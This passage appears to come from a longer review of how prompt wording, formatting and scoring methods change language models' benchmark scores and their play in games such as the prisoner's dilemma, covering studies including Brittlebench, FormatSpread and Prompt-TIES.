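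For Qwen1.5-4B on a collection of science questions, the average difference without any replacement was 2.49, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through reduced the difference to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The difference fell at every depth tested, in all 11 models and on all four collections. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, changing the type of GPU moved the gap between the top two logits by a median of only 0.063. The two figures measure slightly different things, and part of the 2.49 may come from the templates that don't ask for a letter, but wording evidently has a much larger effect than rounding.

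This intervention is stronger evidence than the bound. Liu and Chu changed only the hidden state, so that change must have caused the fall in the difference. Some fall was inevitable, however. If they had replaced every token's hidden state, the remaining layers would have received exactly the second prompt's input, and the difference would have been zero. Since a difference remained, they presumably replaced only the last token's state, so later layers could still draw on the first prompt's wording through the earlier tokens. If so, about a third of the effect of wording had reached the last token after a quarter of the layers, and about 70 per cent after three quarters.

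Wording may affect the answer through different mechanisms in different prompts. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tried five wordings of a counting instruction on Llama-3.2-3B. The right answer was 10. Two wordings produced 10, two produced 8, and the original produced 14. The researchers also decoded the hidden state entering a late layer as if it were the final one. Under the original wording, this gave 10, although the model went on to answer 14. Under one of the two successful wordings, it gave 8, although the model went on to answer 10. The researchers could not find a single mechanism that accounted for all five wordings.

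### Common and rare wordings

A more general explanation is that models are trained to predict the next word of existing text, which doesn't require them to treat two phrasings of a question alike. If one phrasing is common in the training data and the other is rare, training adjusts the model's parameters much more often for the common one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) similarly conjectures that models rely partly on surface patterns learned in training.

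McCoy and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. They asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers written in four ways:

| How the numbers were written | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digits | 46% |
| Lowercase words | 39% |
| Words in capitals | 35% |
| Words in alternating capitals (tWo HuNdReD) | 17% |

The order fits the explanation, although the differences between the first three were not statistically significant. Alternating capitals are very rare in ordinary text and also break words into unusual tokens.

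In another test, the models had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. McCoy and colleagues used numbers above 500 that were not multiples of ten, so that the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. Both models did much better when the prompt opened by saying that the task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Accuracy also rose when the opening sentence said only that the task was to return an answer based on an input. That sentence adds no information and has nothing to do with temperature, so the frequency of conversion problems in the training data can't explain its effect.

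The evidence that models do better on common inputs is also mixed. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21 per cent of likely sentences in a simple cipher and 11 per cent of unlikely ones. The likelihood of the input made no significant difference when GPT-4 reversed sentences, translated them into Pig Latin or formed acronyms. In counting tasks, the effects were mostly small and sometimes favoured less likely inputs. The likelihood of the correct output mattered much more consistently.

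The best wording often differs from one question to the next. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) measured the gap between the best and worst templates for each question and for each dataset as a whole. On average, the gap for a whole dataset was less than half as large, because templates that did well on some questions did badly on others. If common wordings were simply better, the same wording should have been best on most questions. Frequency could still be part of the explanation if the effect depends on how common each combination of wording and question is, but that would be harder to test.

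### Training against sensitivity

One possible remedy is to train a model on several wordings of every example. Sadrieh did this with four open models, using human-written templates for 48 datasets, and tested them on 11 datasets with types of task not included in the training. Shuffling all the wordings together gave the best average score on three of the four models but did little to make the answer to a given question more stable.

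Sadrieh suspected that the wordings were interfering with one another during training. Each training step computes a gradient, which here gives the direction to change each parameter to make the right answer more likely. In Llama3.2-1B, the gradients for at least two wordings of the same examples pointed in opposite directions for 57 per cent of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. The conflict is milder than the 57 per cent suggests, because with five wordings, roughly the average number here, purely random directions would disagree on 94 per cent of parameters.

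Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, combines the gradients by first discarding the smallest 20 per cent of entries in each wording's gradient. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If three wordings produce changes of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, ordinary averaging gives +0.13 and Prompt-TIES gives +0.4. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards entries at random and scales up the others.

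To measure stability, Sadrieh scored each generated answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one and calculated the variance of each question's scores across templates. A question that scores 1 under half of the templates and 0 under the other half has a variance of 0.25. Sadrieh excluded questions that a model failed under every template, because consistent failure would otherwise look like stability. The table compares Prompt-TIES with shuffling and gives the average scores out of 100.

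| Model | Variance, shuffled | Variance, Prompt-TIES | Score, shuffled | Score, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.114 | 0.067 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.124 | 0.056 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.031 | 0.026 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.033 | 0.034 | 59.9 | 55.0 |

The variance fell by about half on the two small models, and accuracy dropped modestly. The larger models were already much more stable and gained little or nothing. Sadrieh trained the larger models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices, and believes that LoRA stops the merging from working. Without a large model trained without LoRA for comparison, we can't tell whether size also matters.

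The gain from Prompt-TIES also depends on how the answer is obtained from the model. When Sadrieh ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them, instead of letting it write one, the method lowered the variance only from 0.165 to 0.151 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 on Qwen3-0.6B. So it may stabilise what a model writes more than how it ranks the options. An experiment that compares the probabilities of two moves in a game is closer to the ranking test, so it will probably benefit less.

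Sadrieh also looked at six questions about cause and effect on which the shuffled version of Llama3.2-1B had been especially erratic. With Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under all seven templates. One of these four asked what resulted from a couple getting engaged, and the model chose the wrong answer every time, that they took some time apart. The shuffled version had chosen the right answer, that they planned a wedding, under three templates. Because Sadrieh picked the six questions for their instability under the shuffled version, some improvement was likely in any case.

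Other methods add a penalty for inconsistency to the training objective. PPCL, for example, penalises differences between the output probabilities for different wordings. In Sadrieh's tests, it had the lowest variance of any method on Llama3.1-8B but the highest on both Qwen models. On the Llama models, it made the output probabilities more alike for familiar tasks and templates, but this advantage disappeared on new ones. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes a related technique that uses the output probabilities for each of two wordings as the training target for the other. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on paraphrased questions, with written-out reasoning, made small models about as consistent as much larger ones. PPCL's loss of advantage on new tasks and templates is a reason to check such gains on tasks and wordings outside the training data.

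The CoIN method pulls the hidden states of equivalent prompts together and pushes those of different examples apart. It usually compares the states at the end of the answer. On the two small models, Sadrieh also tried comparing them at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The hidden states of equivalent prompts became far more alike relative to those of other questions, even on new tasks. But the variance stayed the same or rose slightly, and Qwen3-0.6B's average score fell by 4.4 points.

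This result limits what we can conclude from Liu and Chu's replacement experiment. Replacing one prompt's hidden state with the other's removes every difference at that point, including any that affects the answer. CoIN makes the states more similar overall, but a difference along the gradient can remain and affect the answer.

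## How wording and format change benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Researchers have measured prompt sensitivity mainly on benchmarks because they can rewrite a question and still know the right answer. In some experiments rewording barely changed accuracy, while in one case removing two colons raised it by 78 percentage points. These differences come partly from the models, but also from the kinds of change researchers made and how they scored the replies.

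### Searching for the best and worst formats

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, changed the layout of each prompt but kept its words. It treated a prompt as a series of fields, such as the word "Passage" followed by a colon, a space and the passage itself. Its program, FormatSpread, can replace the colon with another separator, put "Passage" in capitals or lower case, change the spacing between fields, and label the answer options with letters, digits or Roman numerals. It keeps the fields in the same order and uses a set of rules to exclude unnatural layouts.

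FormatSpread estimates the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would require 320,000 answers, so the program uses Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among uncertain options. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's possible accuracy. In each round, it draws one value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution, so promising formats get more tests. It uses half of the answers to find the best format and the other half to find the worst in the same way. With 51,200 answers, the estimate came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the answers equally among the formats came within 4 points.

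Sclar and colleagues tested five open models and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst format's scores was 7.5 points, and the spread for LLaMA-2-13B reached 76 points. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, while LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17 and a maximum of 88. Spreads from different numbers of formats are not comparable, because adding formats can widen a spread but never narrow it.

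In a task that asks which of four types of stereotype a passage contains, accuracy was 4.3 per cent with colons after "passage" and "answer" and 82.6 per cent without them. Guessing would get 25 per cent, so the colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong labels. No format was good in general. Changing the field names from capitals to lower case raised accuracy by 10 points on one task but lowered it by 7 on another. When the format was changed twice in succession, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in only about a third of cases, as it would if the results came in random order. A user therefore can't expect to find a good format by making one small improvement after another.

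Format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that the other model would win by at least 2 points under another format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant. Sadrieh cites a later study that found a similar effect when instructions were paraphrased, based on 6.5 million test instances, 20 models and 39 tasks.

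Prompts often include a few worked examples before the question. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. On the MMLU exam questions, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. Choosing the right character could put any of the three in first place. The larger Llama-3.1-70B was no more stable, with a gap of 40 points on a set of common-sense questions, compared with 29 for the 8B version.

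GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, scoring 79 per cent with "@" between the examples and 33 per cent with "?". Its average over the 30 characters was 69 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which would fall below 6 without the question mark. A score of 33 per cent is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions. With question marks in the prompt, GPT-4o either got most of the questions wrong or replied in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

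### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is a later, broader test by researchers mostly at Meta, and it included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It applied 15 kinds of change to existing benchmarks. Six add word-level noise, such as typing errors, missing small words, extra spaces, and words split in two or run together. Three pad both ends of the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks. Three add context, such as a persona for the model or an emotional phrase. In the last three, GPT-4o paraphrases the question by replacing words, changing the sentence structure or rewriting freely.

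With word-level noise, each word had a 50 per cent chance of a typing error. The extra-space setting inserted one to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten, which can break up words.

To check that the altered questions were still equivalent to the originals, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions with typing errors, deleted words, merged words or split words. GPT-5 judged that only five had lost something essential. Splitting the phrase "greater than", for example, can destroy the logic of a question. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgements matched theirs 94 per cent of the time. Experts also rated the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and 98 per cent of the ratings were in the top two marks. These checks show that the questions could still be answered, but they might have become harder. People would probably also make more mistakes if half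 the words were misspelt, but Romanou and colleagues did not test people on the altered questions.

The table shows results for some of the eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using prompts without worked examples. Each loss is in percentage points and comes from the most damaging change in its group.

| Model | Original score | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
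|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The table shows the worst change in each group, so it overstates the typical loss. Claude's losses from the six kinds of word-level noise ranged from 0.2 points (spaces around punctuation) to 6.5 points (extra spaces throughout the text). Still, heavy noise clearly lowered every model's score, while only GPT-5 lost much from paraphrasing.

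Padding lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point, but each of the other 12 changes lowered it by at least 3.5 points. Adding spaces around punctuation reduced its score by 3.7 points and no other model's by more than 1.1. A loss of around four points from almost any edit, however slight, suggests a common cause. GPT-5 may have seen the original questions in training and done better on the familiar wording, although that wouldn't easily explain why adding a persona lowered its score by 4 points. Or something other than the wording may have differed between the original run and the altered ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The size of the paraphrase effect is also very uncertain. When they resampled the six benchmarks, the 95 per cent interval for the loss of 5.7 points ran from 0.7 to 12.4.

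Effects were larger when the models had to write out a solution. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level noise cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37 to 1 per cent. The model often copied split words from the prompt into its program, where a space inside a name stops the code from running. On the GSM8K maths problems, padding cut the same model's score from 65 to 20 per cent, but added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 54 to 66 per cent. A persona or an emotional phrase is unlikely to improve arithmetic that much, so the added text may have changed how the model presented its answers.

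Combining changes usually lowered scores further. Some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by about 45 points, and the result depended on which change was applied first.

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases. This figure counts any change of order, including a swap between two models with almost equal scores. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, better measures how much the order changed. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, so the rankings hardly changed. Line breaks and quotation marks at the ends of the prompt gave 0.63 and 0.67, so the rankings changed much more.

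Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, known as chain-of-thought, gave little protection against small errors in the question. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without chain-of-thought and by 2.38 points with it. Chain-of-thought did raise accuracy overall, changing 4.1 per cent of the answers from wrong to right and 1.7 per cent from right to wrong. GPT-5 also rated the reasoning two to three points lower out of 100 on the altered questions.

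### Newer models

Much of the recent evidence on prompt wording concerns outcomes other than accuracy. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models to choose what to protect first, for example whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain. It found no statistically reliable shift in the models' priorities across 262 paraphrases that two judges had approved. This is encouraging for studies of choice, although individual choices can change in opposite directions and leave the average the same.

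*AlienBench* (2026) has models describe a creature from another planet and scores how unusual its structure is. One model averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with each of five rewordings. Each rewording's average comes from only ten replies, and one rewording adds that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which arguably changes the request.

Better models may also look more stable because they make fewer mistakes. Xie, Liang and colleagues found in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* that higher average performance went with lower variance across 132,000 prompt variants. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since a model that averages 98 per cent over ten wordings can't fall far below that on many of them. A fair comparison between old and new models therefore needs questions that the new models still sometimes get wrong.

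### The case against rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Some scoring programs look for an answer in a fixed form and mark correct replies in any other form as wrong. Others take the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, without checking a written reply. Suppose the right option is B, but the prompt leads the model to begin its reply with "The correct answer is". All the option letters then have tiny probabilities as the first token, and their ranking may be a poor guide to which one the model would eventually name. A different template could make the model begin with the letter, and its measured accuracy would jump even if its full reply would have named B with either template.

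To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates written by GPT-4o. The templates varied the wording of the instructions, the labels on the options and the way of asking for an answer. All the models used greedy decoding. The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

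Under probability scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged the answers instead, accuracy averaged 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The other three open models had standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.1 points with Gemini as the judge. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini changed these four standard deviations by less than 0.1 points. Model rankings were also more stable with a judge than under probability scoring. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the same four open models.

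| Benchmark | Probability scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The correlation for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is still low when the judge scores the answers. However, with only four models, small differences in accuracy can change the ranking.

A good scoring program can do as well as a judge. For MATH, a set of competition maths problems, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The rank correlation over all seven models was 0.96 whether the software or a judge scored the answers. This supports their argument that the problem is crude scoring rather than automatic scoring in general.

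Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Correctness was the same under every template on 73 per cent of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But correctness changed at least once on the other 27 per cent, and on 48 per cent of the GPQA Diamond questions. Rigid scoring can't explain those changes, because people had read the answers.

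A question counts as stable only if all 12 answers agree, which is a demanding test. If each template independently had a 2.6 per cent chance of reversing the usual result, 27 per cent of questions would show at least one reversal. Some of the reversals may be noise between runs, which greedy decoding doesn't fully remove. This noise can't be separated from the effects of the templates without repeated runs of the same template.

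### How far the two studies conflict

Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and the labels but left the substance of the question alone. Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, mostly altered or added to the question itself. Both findings could be right, because a model can cope with new instructions and still misread a question full of typing errors.

The results are most comparable on paraphrasing, where they partly agree. In Brittlebench, the worst paraphrase lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by at most 1.2 points. GPT-5 lost more, but it lost similar amounts under almost every kind of edit, so it is doubtful that paraphrasing itself caused the drop.

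Hua and colleagues' objection may also apply to Brittlebench's scoring. Its program reads only the letter inside a special answer tag, so a correct reply without the tag presumably counts as wrong. Wrong answers alone probably don't explain some of the lowest scores. When the prompt included worked examples, adding quotation marks at both ends cut Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 33 to 11 per cent. Guessing would get roughly 20 to 25 per cent, so many of the model's replies probably had no letter that the program could read. The same problem may have contributed to the large changes in ranking when the prompt had quotation marks or line breaks at its ends.

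The chain-of-thought test excluded replies from which the program could extract no answer. Without chain-of-thought, the three changes used in that test lowered Claude's score by 2.8 points, compared with an average of 5.1 points for the same changes in Brittlebench's main results. Unreadable replies may not explain the whole gap, because the instructions and the weighting of the benchmarks may also differ between the two analyses. But 2.8 points is probably a better estimate of how much the noise harmed Claude's choice of answer.

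The scoring method mattered in the earlier work too. Sclar and colleagues found that 24 per cent of single format changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points when the program compared the start of the reply with the right answer, and 11 per cent did when it compared the probabilities of the options. The second method avoids unreadable replies but has the weakness that Hua and colleagues describe. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows another weakness, that the probability of an answer depends on how the test's writers phrased it. Scoring each option by its best paraphrase narrowed the score gaps the paper studied by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC questions.

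When a language model judges the answers, the choice of judge can also affect the measured variability. In Hua and colleagues' data, the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The judge's own prompt may matter too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether agreement between judges depends on phrases such as "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge".

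The evidence suggests that the largest score differences between prompts are largely due to how answers are scored. Wording and format still matter when the answers are readable or people mark them, but they usually change average accuracy by a few points. The effect on a single question can be larger, and a study of one game is closer to a single question than to a benchmark average. Experimenters can check for the scoring problem by counting unreadable replies separately for each wording.

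### Reducing format sensitivity without retraining

One simple remedy is to describe the format in the prompt. When Su and colleagues named the character that separated the worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy rose by 14 points. If the prompt doesn't name the separator, they recommend using a line break or an exclamation mark.

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared several more general methods on eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and ten formats, with two worked examples in each prompt. Batch calibration gave the best results. It estimates how strongly a format favours each answer by averaging that answer's log probability over a batch of B questions. It then subtracts this average from the answer's log probability on the current question:

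score(y) = log P(y | x) − (1/B) Σᵢ log P(y | xᵢ)

Here x is the current question, the xᵢ are the questions in the batch, and y is a possible answer. Suppose a format makes a model favour "yes", with average log probabilities of −0.25 for "yes" and −1.6 for "no". On one question the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 (log probabilities of −0.51 and −0.92). Subtracting the averages gives calibrated scores of −0.26 for "yes" and 0.68 for "no". The answer changes to "no" because the model gave "yes" a lower probability than it usually does under that format.

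Batch calibration raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread in accuracy on six, with almost no extra computation. However, it works best when the correct answers are divided fairly evenly among the answer options. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one option correct 90 per cent of the time, its performance fell more than that of any other method.

Template ensembles average the probabilities of each answer over several formats. This narrowed the spread on four of the eight models but reduced accuracy, because one bad format could lower the average. Sensitivity-aware decoding, which penalises answers whose probability changes a lot when random words in the prompt change, ranked last overall.

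Seleznyov and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with LoRA on examples in many formats. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread fell for only one model and rose for another. Sadrieh likewise got little extra stability from training larger models with LoRA. Adding a penalty for inconsistent answers led to lower accuracy and a wider spread than LoRA with varied formats alone.

Seleznyov and colleagues found that all eight models were more sensitive to format when they wrote an answer by greedy decoding, which had to match the expected text exactly, than when the program compared the probabilities of the options. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation over formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. They therefore recommend comparing probabilities where possible. Yet Hua and colleagues found probability scoring extremely unstable for a model of the same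 name and size. The two worked examples in Seleznyov and colleagues' prompts may explain much of the conflict, because they show the model what form the answer should take. Without such examples, the probabilities of the option letters are a less reliable sign of what the model would write.

Large models were much less sensitive to format. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The large models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Commercial services don't always reveal probabilities, so Seleznyov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 each question in several formats and took the most common answer. This majority voting reduced the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3 and left accuracy almost unchanged, but each extra format requires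 another query.

These methods assume that every question has a right answer, and some would distort measurements of a model's choices. If a model plays Rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each, a majority vote over enough formats will almost always return Rock. Batch calibration would subtract a general preference for cooperation along with any bias from the format. For a game, averaging the probabilities over formats is safer because it keeps the mixture of moves, but it hides how much they vary between formats. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range across formats, and *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports the worst, original and best accuracy over a set of checked rewordings. The same practice would suit games, using the probability of each move instead of accuracy.

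## How system prompts and move requests change play in games

A typical game prompt has four parts: a persona that tells the model who it is and what it wants, a description of the game, a record of play so far, and a request for the next move. Many researchers put the first two in the system prompt and the last two in the prompt for each move, while others resend all four every round. Each part can change a model's choices, but the effects differ so much between models that results for one are a poor guide to another.

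### The persona

Ye and colleagues rewrote the first three parts one at a time in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same model. Mutual defection gave each player 1 point, and the other payoffs were the 5, 3 and 0 given earlier. They ran 30 games with each version of the prompt, normally at a temperature of 0.3. The table shows the change in cooperation in percentage points. Brackets mark changes that were not statistically significant.

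| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: paragraph to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: paragraph to table | (−1.2) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Game: standard to moral description | +19.3 | (+0.8) | (−9.0) | +2.2 |
| Game: standard to risk description | (+4.7) | +3.3 | (−7.5) | −6.7 |
| Record: table to narrative | −6.2 | (+0.2) | (+9.0) | (+0.5) |

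Ye and colleagues wrote a persona with four instructions for the model: maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play, adjust its strategy to gain an advantage, and stay competitive. They presented the persona as a two-sentence paragraph, a list of four bullet points, and a table with a label for each instruction. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of its moves with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list.

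The paragraph and the list differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The paragraph mentions competitiveness only in its closing words, "while staying competitive". The list makes it a separate command, "Stay strategic and competitive", which a model might give more weight. But the table contains the same four phrases as the list, word for word, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 97 per cent of the time with the table. Those phrases alone therefore can't explain why its cooperation collapsed with the list. The bullet layout may have caused the collapse, or the table's labels may have prevented it. For example, the table labels the command to stay competitive "Style", which could make it sound like a manner of playing instead of a goal.

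Wording remains a plausible explanation for Gemini's behavior, because the list and the table lowered its cooperation by almost the same amount. The list had a strong effect on Claude and the table a much weaker one, while DeepSeek's play changed more with the table than with the list.

GPT-5.2's cooperation also varied a great deal between games with the list. The 95 per cent interval for the fall in cooperation ran from 62.0 to 88.3 points, which with 30 pairs of games implies a standard deviation of about 35 points between pairs. Most of this spread must come from the games with the list, because nearly every game with the paragraph was fully cooperative. Cooperation with the list averaged 23 per cent, so the standard deviation would have been 42 points if each of those games had been either all cooperation or all defection. Most of them therefore probably fell into defection while a few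 stayed largely cooperative, so few had cooperation rates near the average.

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which 100 agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent over 15 rounds. Each agent's profile was written either as bullet points or as prose. With GPT-5.2, an agent chose the same type of action under both versions 99.7 per cent of the time, but responded to the same agent only 55.1 per cent of the time. The second figure exaggerates the effect of layout, because every round without a repost or reply counts as a disagreement, and two runs with identical profiles would also differ somewhat. Averages over 30 pairs of runs are better evidence, and they show that the share of responses to agents with different opinions was 5.2 percentage points higher with prose profiles. Here, too, the content differed a little, because the bullet points gave an agent's opinion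 as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, while the prose put it into words.

### Playing against a copy

The effect of a new persona can depend on the opponent. Ye and colleagues had each model play four simple programs as well as a copy of itself. One program always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. For each change of prompt they calculated

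S_fixed = ¼ Σ |change in cooperation against each program|

S_copy = |change in cooperation against a copy|

A = S_copy − S_fixed

They call a positive A amplification and a negative A attenuation. The absolute values stop opposite effects from cancelling out. If a new persona raised cooperation by 30 points against one program and lowered it by 30 against another, a plain average would be zero. The next table gives the size of the effect in percentage points when the persona's format changes from a paragraph to a list or a table.

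| Model | List, against programs | List, against a copy | Table, against programs | Table, against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

With the list, the effect was larger for three models when they played copies of themselves, but smaller for DeepSeek. The larger effect is easy to explain, because both copies get the new persona and each reacts to the other's moves. Suppose that each player has a 1 per cent chance of defecting in any round, and that after the first defection both defect for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds, they will cooperate in about 91 per cent of moves on average. If a new persona raises the chance of defecting to 10 per cent, cooperation falls to about 42 per cent. Against a program that always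 cooperates, the model has nothing to retaliate against, so the same change would lower its cooperation only from 99 to 90 per cent.

The payoffs fit this account. When two players go from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, their cooperation rate falls by 100 percentage points and each player's payoff falls from 3 to 1, or 0.02 per percentage point. GPT-5.2's payoff fell by 1.48 per round while its cooperation rate fell by 75.2 percentage points, which is almost exactly the same ratio, so its copies must mostly have ended up defecting together.

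DeepSeek's payoff fell at only half this rate, by about 0.013 for a drop of 1.3 percentage points in cooperation. That matches the loss from a one-sided defection, which gives the two players 5 points between them instead of 6. About eight such defections in 600 moves would produce this change. DeepSeek probably cooperated with its copy almost all the time under both personas, so there was little variation in its play for the list to disrupt. The random program and the one that always defects gave it more reason to defect, so the persona could affect its play more.

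The results for the table persona are harder to explain this way. Changing the paragraph to a table shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 59 points against the four programs, but by only 1 point against a copy. Against the programs, cooperation under the list fell between the levels for the paragraph and the table, since the gaps between paragraph and list (27.1) and between list and table (31.8) add up to the gap between paragraph and table (58.9). Against a copy, the paragraph and table produced nearly the same level of cooperation, and the list produced a different one. Amplification therefore depends on the particular rewrite as well as on the model, and a test against simple programs could lead researchers to flag the wrong version of a prompt as the risky one.

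The two kinds of game also differed in how the prompt described the opponent. In games against a program, the prompt described an opponent with a fixed policy, and in games between copies it described another model "with the same prompt framing". The second description gives some reason to expect the opponent to make the same choice, which favours cooperation. A therefore includes both the effect of two players reacting to each other and the effect of the different description. Using the same description in both kinds of game would separate these effects. Comparing only the first round would also help, because neither player has anything to react to yet.

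### The description of the game

Ye and colleagues kept the paragraph persona and described the game in three ways. The standard version named the prisoner's dilemma and called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moral version offered a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 19.3 points higher with the moral version, the largest significant effect of any description on any model.

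The risk version kept the payoffs but described cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as riskier. This is misleading, because cooperating can earn 0 points and defecting always earns at least 1. A model that relies on this description is following bad advice, so a change in its play is not clearly a fault.

GPT-5.2's cooperation rate with the standard description also differed between the two experiments. In the framing experiment, the rate rose by 19.3 points from the standard description, so it must have started at 80.7 per cent or lower. In the persona experiment, with the same persona paragraph, it was 98.2 per cent. The base prompt printed in the paper asks for "a reasonable action", while the standard description in the framing experiment sets the goal of maximising total points. This difference may explain the gap, but nobody tested it separately.

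*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports an even larger effect of description in a bluffing game. Each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The player with the higher claim gets 3 points, and if they tie, each gets 1. Players also set a threshold and challenge any opponent whose claim reaches it. If the claim was a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If it was true, the challenger loses 2 points and the other player gains 2.

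Pechon-Elkins and Chun described this game as a narrative with claims and challenges, as a formal mechanism, and as a bare list of payoffs. Each of two models played ten games against itself under each description. The table shows how often the models bluffed when their number was 3 or lower, with about 100 moves per cell.

| Description | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 7.9% | 58.8% |
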